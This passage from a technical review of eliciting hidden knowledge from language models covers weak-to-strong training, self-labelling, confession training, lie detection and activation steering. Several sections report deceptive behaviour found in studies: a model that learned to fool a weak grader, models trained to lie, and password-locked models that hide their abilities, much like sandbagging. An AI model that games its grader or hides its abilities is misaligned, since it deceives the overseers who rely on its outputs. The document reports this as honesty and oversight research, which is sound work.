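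The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a student does better than its supervisor. They hoped for this because the large model may already know how to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task it is.

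They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and students nearly always beat their supervisors. By how much depended on the task:

- **Language tasks.** On 22 sets of questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.
- **Chess puzzles.** Students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as they were, but almost nothing from the smallest supervisors.
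- **Judging chatbot replies.** Students usually recovered about 10% when they had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer.

The last result is the most worrying, since developers use models of this kind to train chatbots.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the performance gap. It would be like the human simulator, but with a small model in place of the human judge. Some students did move toward copying. When they were much larger than their supervisors, they often improved at first and then got worse as they picked up the supervisor's errors, sometimes before they had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

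Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. If a label is "false" but the student gives "true" a probability near 1, the extra term pushes it to keep its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped less, or did harm, when the two models were closer in size. For chess, training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, worked better.

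Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which is a good sign. But Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. Training on human writing gives a model much more practice at predicting what people believe than at predicting a small model's mistakes, so it may copy human errors more readily. The training text also contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, but no examples of abilities that people lack.

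### Later work on weak supervision

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on the student's error and finds that these depend mainly on how good the supervisor is and on whether the student trains so long that it fits the supervisor's mistakes.

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was one with 4 billion, and the task was again to judge chatbot replies. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

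One of their methods, which recovered 93%, combined weak labels with contrast-consistent search. The agent used the weak labels to decide which of the probe's two groups contained the better replies. It then gave less weight to examples where the probe and the supervisor disagreed. Finally, it adjusted the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.

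The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 97% may come from fitting the test questions. Results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap when judging mathematics and 47% when judging programs, about twice the human researchers' result on programs. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made judgements of programs worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training data. That method had recovered 78% on the original task, but here it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their measure of the model's preferences was too crude because it used only the model's scores for the tokens A and B.

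### Training on the model's own labels

A model can also supply the labels itself. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm called internal coherence maximisation (ICM) searches for a set of labels that fit together, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on them. If $D$ is the set of questions $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$, the score of the whole set is

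$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled questions}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from the others, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as correct. Without this term, the search could get a high score by giving every question the same label.

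One of the researchers' examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The claims can be labeled true or false in four ways without contradiction. In two of these, the choices labeled more harmless are honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code. No single idea explains either combination, so each label is hard to predict from the rest. The other two labelings are "false, true, false, true" and its opposite. Both follow a simple pattern, but the model knows what "harmless" means and gives the first a higher probability. The wording of the task thus helps determine which of two opposite labelings is correct, a question that contrast-consistent search leaves open.

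Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
2. It picks another question and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the result if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by $d$, it keeps the result with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

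The number $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 points therefore has a 61% chance of being kept at the start, but only 8% once $T$ has reached 2. Keeping some of these changes early on helps the search recover from a bad start. ICM can also return to questions it has already labelled. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

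The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources, with contrast-consistent search for comparison.

| Task | Model's own labels (ICM) | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
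| Which reply is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label each) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | Not tested |

The blog posts are the most relevant to questions that people can't answer. Five people who tried the task were right 60% of the time, so a model that only predicted human guesses should have scored about 60% too. The models may have seen some of these public datasets in pretraining, which Wen and colleagues could not check. They could rule this out when they used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own data. In evaluations by another Anthropic model, the assistant matched one trained with human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming.

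ICM fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues showed this by imagining someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing at this person's preferences. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting guess about which patterns are likely, and coherent labels are the ones this prior makes most probable. Because "better" is unlikely to mean "mentions the sun" under this prior, the most coherent labels would not match that person's preferences.

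### When another pattern stands out more

Anyone with the answers would notice the failure in the sun experiment. It would be worse if the model settled on a wrong concept and applied it consistently. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test for this in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In place of ICM, they used a method that takes less compute and often produces equally accurate labels. The model labels some examples, then labels more with those labeled examples in its prompt, and repeats this for several rounds. The researchers also tested probes, including some trained on easy questions with known answers.

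Most methods separated political statements by political leaning instead of by truth, although the prompt clearly asked for truth. They were also poor at telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, partly because features such as length stood out more. Results often got worse when malicious examples were rare or missing from the training data, as they would be in practice. The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the solutions, and the low-compute substitute for ICM labelled all the liberal opinions correct.

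No method did well on all three tests, and neither combining several probes nor adding easy labelled questions reliably solved the problem. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so those might do better. But the confidence term that worked well for Burns and colleagues also strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, which could be a wrong concept. On questions that nobody can check, this failure might go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

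### Rewarding disclosure

Another approach trains the model to report what was wrong with its answer, rather than to give a better one. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers a request as usual. After a further message, it writes a confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate model rewards the confession for honesty alone. The confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting a fault.

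In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, and later reports that it missed the required lengths. A confession about the sales report could list the conflicting figures under uncertainties. However, OpenAI tested for broken instructions and other misbehaviour, not for useful facts that an answer left out.

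Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it broke no instruction. If it had broken an instruction in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI attributes this to an honest account usually being easier to produce than a false one that convinces a grader. OpenAI did not run a comparison with the same flawed reward but without confession training, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from that training.

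It is also doubtful that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the confessions they analysed from before or after it. Most of the remaining failures came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. The training may therefore have made the model more thorough, which would mean it brought out unused knowledge but did little to reduce concealment.

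Anthropic's November 2025 comparison of honesty methods, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, dealt with concealment more directly because it included models trained to lie. According to a summary, simple methods worked best. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five settings. Models asked to classify their own statements as true or false did so with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88.

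Training only on honest reports about earlier answers raised the rate from 27% to 52%. Such training seems to help only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied, rather than only answers it already gets right, such as that elephants are larger than mice. Anthropic's researchers also tried to make the model always honest in a marked part of its output, but this worked no better than training it to be honest in general. That result is evidence against the idea that a model becomes candid because its confession is separate, although OpenAI used a more capable model and a different kind of training.

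Later results are mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, and found that they also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. But in August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that models fine-tuned to detect lies barely beat models given only a suitable prompt on new kinds of lies, and that larger prompted models often did better. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that looked for training methods to make models less deceptive. The agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on a test of deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Cooney and colleagues found that many models trained to lie may not believe the opposite of what they state, so there is reason for some caution about scores on such models.

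### Does training release old knowledge or teach new knowledge?

A model that improves after fine-tuning may have learned something new. Researchers can check by limiting what the model could learn from the training data. A model can't learn to program in general from one correct program, so when a single demonstration restored most of a locked model's ability, the model must already have had that ability. For factual knowledge, researchers can leave every tested fact out of the training data, as in the experiments that improved recall or made censored models more honest.

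ICM's labels were mostly correct, so Wen and colleagues also tested whether any labels with the same accuracy would work as well. They took correct labels and changed some at random until the accuracy matched ICM's, then gave models each set as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels always led to much better results. Since both sets were equally accurate, the difference must come from which labels were wrong, and the researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

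Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which should have taught them nothing useful, yet performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. A small gain after training on good demonstrations might therefore come from the disturbance caused by training itself, not from what the demonstrations showed. To measure this effect, researchers could train a similar model that never had the ability on the same demonstrations.

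The ceiling in weak-to-strong experiments raises the same question. Burns and colleagues describe it as everything the strong model knows, but they measure it by training the model on correct labels, which can also teach it new things. With enough labels, a model could presumably learn even an arbitrary preference, such as one for poems about the sun. If part of the ceiling comes from new knowledge of this kind, a strong model that used everything it originally knew would still fall short of the ceiling.

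### When is elicitation complete?

A successful attempt shows that a model has some knowledge, but a failed one never proves that it doesn't. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a prompt that nobody has tried might still bring it out. A failure is nevertheless evidence, and its strength depends on how often the method works when the knowledge is there. If the chance that the model has the knowledge was $p$ beforehand, and the method would bring it out with probability $r$, the chance after a failure is

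$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

If the chance $p$ that a model has some knowledge starts at 50%, a failed attempt to elicit it lowers $p$ to about 9% if the method elicits knowledge the model has 90% of the time, but only to 33% if it does so half the time. Repeating a method helps only if the attempts can fail for different reasons. If a reinforcement learning run never produces a correct answer to reward, ten more runs from the same starting point are likely to fail too.

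Locked models are useful for estimating $r$, but the estimate is probably too high for abilities that nobody hid on purpose, and it applies only to methods like those tested. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents later showed that the two researchers had not come close to the limit after a week of work. The researchers could measure this shortfall only because they had correct labels.

A model can still have unused ability when its score stops rising during training. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a password-locked model on good criticisms of faulty programs, and its performance levelled off well below what it could do with the password. To someone without the password, the model would have seemed to have reached its limit.

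## Can changing a model's internal states make it act on what it knows?

Changing a model's activations can make it act on some of what it knows, but the gains are usually small and often come with new errors. It works better for changing how readily a model answers or declines than for making it include a particular fact it had left out. When a probe can detect an error, reporting it to a person or another program is often more useful than changing the activations to correct the answer.

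### How steering works

Steering means adding a vector, which is a list of numbers, to a model's activations while it runs. The parameters stay the same. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the basic formula as

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and one token, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The later layers then work from $h'$ instead of $h$.

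The most common way to find $v$ is to subtract one average from another. To steer towards truth, for example, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model and computes

$$v = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}},$$

where each $\mu$ is the average of the activations for one group. Another way is to train a truth probe and use its weights as $v$. The two vectors can point in quite different directions.

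### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to close the gap between what a model represents and what it writes. Each layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B has several attention heads that work in parallel, and the researchers trained a separate probe on each head. The best probe distinguished true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, and the researchers reported a 40-point gap between the accuracy of probes and that of the model's own answers. That gap compares two different tasks, because a probe could judge about half the answers correctly by guessing, whereas a model that has to write an answer has no such baseline.

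Li and colleagues then chose the heads whose probes did best, 48 in the main setting, and shifted each one's output by

$$\alpha \sigma \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the truth direction for that head and $\sigma$ is how much its activations normally vary along that direction. They scored answers by multiplying the share that were true by the share that were informative, since a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. In Vicuna, another version, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined scores imply that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%.

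Prompting worked better than steering on LLaMA 7B itself. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting solved examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, steering scored 43.5%, and combining the two scored 51.4%. Steering with the same truth directions also raised accuracy on three other sets of questions, but by only 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

The choice of vector strongly affected the results. Steering with the difference between averages raised LLaMA 7B's score from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's own weights and 31.2% for a random direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark confirmed in 2024 that the difference between averages steers better, including on unfamiliar kinds of input.

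Some later results were much worse. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, at six strengths each. None of the 42 combinations corrected any false answers. However, the experiment used probe directions, which tend to steer poorly, and changed only one layer at one token.

### The clinical triage study

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of changing a model's activations on a task where errors could harm patients. The model read a patient's message and recommended an action, such as calling an ambulance or booking a routine follow-up. There were 400 cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those 200 contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance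 programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those contained a hazard.

A program counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "urgent care". By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

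The researchers tried three kinds of change to Qwen's activations:

- They trained a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught.
- They added the average difference between caught and missed hazards to layer 22, which they call activation patching.
- They added the same kind of difference to layer 23, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

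They also tested Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can adjust. The table shows how many missed hazards each change corrected and how many correct detections it turned into misses.

| Model | Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
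| Steerling-8B | Hazard concepts set to high but realistic levels | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B | Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
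| Qwen 2.5 7B | Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best change would have raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 out of 144. These counts cover only hazards, so they don't show whether the stronger vectors also made Qwen recommend urgent care for harmless cases. In Steerling, changing the hazard concepts was no better than changing random ones. Almost all of its concept activations were already close to zero, so the model probably relied on other routes.

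Basu and colleagues suggest that changing the sparse autoencoder features had no effect because later layers compensated. The edit would give the same zeros if it had never changed the model's internal states, so the result would be more informative alongside a similar edit known to change the output. The two vector methods are nearly the same method applied at neighbouring layers, so their similar results are less informative than two independent tests would be.

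### What the 53-point gap compares

The paper reports a 53-point gap between knowledge and action by subtracting Qwen's 45.1% from the probe's 98.2%, but the two figures measure different things. The 98.2% is an AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, and the 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one threshold. A model could rank all 400 cases perfectly and still catch only 45% of the hazards if it recommended urgent action only for the most severe ones.

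A like-for-like comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it raised 40 false alarms, as Qwen did, and then compare the share of hazards each caught. The paper doesn't give the probe's share at that threshold, but its other results set a lower limit. The probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, so it made 15 mistakes. It therefore caught at least 129 of the 144 hazards (89.6%) and raised at most 15 false alarms. The probe leads Qwen by at least 44 points in the share of hazards caught, and by 26 points in overall accuracy (96.25% against 70.25%).

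Most of this gap may come from the program the researchers used to read Qwen's replies. It missed advice addressed to the care coordinator, such as a suggestion to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version raised Qwen's measured detection rate to 72.9%, which reduces the gap's lower limit from 44 points to about 17. Some of the remaining misses may not be errors either, because 37 of the hazards concerned privacy or keeping up with prescriptions, and a good reply to those need not recommend urgent care.

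The probe's score may also overstate what the model knew. Hazards made up 66% of the physician's cases but only 6% of the real messages, so a classifier that could only tell which set a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. Probes on the earliest layer already reached 0.96, which suggests that much of the signal was in the wording. A better test would report the two sets separately and include a classifier that reads only the text. The study is good evidence that steering left most of the errors in place, but weak evidence of how much unused knowledge the model had.

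### Realigning knowledge and prediction

A more successful method changes the activations differently for each question. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, train two linear probes on the same activations. A knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and a prediction probe learns to predict the option the model will choose. If the two disagree, the method changes the activations until the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's:

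$$h' = h + W\,(W^\top W)^{-1}(k - p).$$

Here $k$ and $p$ are the two probes' lists of scores for the options, and $W$ contains the prediction probe's weights. Suppose that for option B the knowledge probe gives a score of 2 and the prediction probe gives −1. The formula moves the activations just far enough to raise the prediction probe's score to 2, and leaves everything that probe doesn't read unchanged. The researchers can also enlarge the correction to strengthen its effect.

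The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the method changed six layers.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Realigned | Its knowledge probe | Qwen 2.5 7B | Realigned | Its knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ (age stereotypes) | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| BBQ (religious stereotypes) | 67.6 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
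| BBH (algorithmic puzzles) | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| BBH (language puzzles) | 59.6 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

Adding a fixed vector raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA only to 62.3%, so adjusting the change to each question helped considerably. Realignment also helped larger models, raising Qwen3 14B's accuracy on the same test from 71.6% to 77.7%.

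The largest gains came on tests of misconceptions and stereotypes, where a model may have learned a bad answering habit. On about half of the BBQ questions, the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that option 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the knowledge probes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general shift towards one kind of answer. There was almost nothing to recover on science, social science and medical questions, where the knowledge probes were at most 0.2 points more accurate than the models.

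In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the knowledge probe was also more accurate than the realigned model, so on a multiple-choice test a developer could use the probe's answer instead. Realignment would be more valuable if it improved answers that the model writes in its own words, but it had little effect on those. When Qwen answered without options, realignment raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% and lowered it on GSM8K from 91.6% to 90.7%. Before realignment, Qwen scored only 47.8% on GSM8K when choosing among options, so letting it write out an answer helped much more than realignment did. Probes trained on one test also often failed to work on another.

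### Changing willingness to answer

Other successes in 2026 mostly changed whether a model answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions that it could decline to answer. The model declined 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports that steering raised the number of questions a model declined from 132 to 316 out of 400, but cautions that an added vector can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally use it.

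This kind of steering can remove errors without supplying correct answers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) gave three models 4,000 questions, many about obscure subjects, and steered them towards "unknown". They divided the wrong answers into uncertain ones, which changed when the model answered again, and confident ones, which stayed mostly the same. Steering raised the share of questions the models declined by 18 to 44 percentage points where they had made uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had made confident ones. It also raised the share by 1 to 7 points where they had answered correctly.

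In a third group of questions, the model's main answer was wrong but at least one of five further attempts was right. Steering corrected 3% to 11% of these wrong answers, and a random vector corrected about as many. The groups had only 33 to 71 questions each, and pushing a model towards "unknown" is an unlikely way to retrieve a fact. Still, the comparison with a random vector shows why a few corrected answers are weak evidence that steering brought out knowledge.

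Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried to make models state the fact itself. In many of the failures they studied, the first token of the correct answer was readable from the middle layers, but another token scored higher at the end. They raised the correct token's support in the final activations to a level typical of the model's successful answers. In most of their models, this gave the correct token the highest score in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, because the edit set only the first token and the model had to produce the rest. The method also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it helps diagnose failures but isn't a form of elicitation.

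### Why reading and changing can come apart

Suppose two of a model's activations are $(1 + n, n)$ for true statements and $(-1 + n, n)$ for false ones, where $n$ varies widely with the formality of the text. The best probe has direction $(1, -1)$. It subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels $n$ and gives 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements is $(2, 0)$. Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second number, which later layers might use to choose a formal or casual style. The probe uses the second number only to cancel $n$, and changing that number doesn't make a false statement look more like a true one.

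Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$v_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among statements of the same kind and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for this variation, as a good probe does, and a very large one leaves just the difference between averages. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the direction that was best for reading shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. Across three models, ten layers, and the concepts of truth and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the difference between averages in 59 of 60 cases.

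The best layer for reading a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that, in models that handle several kinds of media, probes read a concept best where its representation is fully formed, while steering usually works best earlier, before the model has settled on a token. A change can also fail to affect a decision because it comes too late or is made at a place the model doesn't use for that decision. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along most of its probe directions changed behaviour as expected, but steering along the one for the audience's expertise did not, even though a probe could read that expertise.

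The internal signal of an error sometimes overlaps with the computation needed to avoid it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of 29 ways of adding fixed vectors to the model's internal states reliably improved its accuracy on 1,273 questions. Steering along the direction for refusing requests did work, so the failures weren't caused by a bug in the code. About 88% of the direction for these errors overlapped with a general direction separating correct from incorrect reasoning. Removing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

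Liu's probe was 71.6% accurate, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always giving the more common answer, so this is a weaker test of steering than one that starts from a reliable probe. A small neural network trained to make a different change for each case raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. This is encouraging for learned changes, but a single modest gain among many experiments may be partly luck.

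Replacing a model's activations entirely can also fail. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), copying activations from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero.

### Acting on the probe's warning from outside

An outside system can use a probe's warning without changing the model's activations. Basu and colleagues suggest this for triage, and their results support it well. If every case the probe flagged went to a nurse, at least 129 of the 144 hazards would reach someone, compared with about 80 under the best steering. Real use would be harder because hazards are rarer. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 messages contain a hazard, and the probe catches 90% of those and flags 6% of the harmless messages. The nurse would see 54 hazards and about 56 false alarms, which might still be far better than reading all 1,000.

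*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this approach on questions about financial documents, where reviewers could check only 10% to 30% of the answers. For models that tended to commit to wrong answers, using the probe's scores to choose which answers to check caught more errors than any method based on the output. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose output scores were already informative, combining those scores worked just as well as the probe. The probe adds very little computation, but the developer needs labelled examples to train it and access to the model's activations.

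A system can also withhold answers that a probe scores poorly. When Liu's system kept only the 60% of answers with the best probe scores, accuracy on those was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Withholding the rest did not correct them, and someone else would have to answer those questions. Taking the most common of ten answers gave a similar accuracy, 72.7%, and still answered every question, but it took ten times as much computation.

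Sending the warning back to the model is riskier. When Goel and colleagues told models to recheck their work after a probe gave a warning, the models made correct answers wrong about as often as they fixed wrong ones. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that inserting extra text into every mathematics solution was often harmful. Intervening only when a probe predicted failure gave modest gains, although one such intervention still made 14 correct solutions wrong.

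Steering can also be limited to questions that a probe flags. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, this kept 65% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors in Llama, 84% in Qwen and 95% in Gemma. In Llama, it reduced the extra abstentions on correctly answered questions from 7 points to 2. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance that a trigger for steering should keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and at least halve those on correctly answered questions. The probe met this standard only in Qwen, and a trigger based on the model's uncertainty about its first token met it only in Llama.

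Text added to a model's reasoning can affect its actions much more than a steering vector. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b moved through a small maze with a key and a locked door. A steering vector for a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. The probe measured how settled the choice was, not which move it was, so this result doesn't show that steering failed on a move that could be read from the model's internal states. Adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice switched the move in 62.5% of cases when the model was at least 95% confident in its first choice, and in every case when its confidence was below 70%. A specific warning in the model's reasoning could therefore correct many errors, but a mistaken warning could just as easily replace a good move with a bad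 one.
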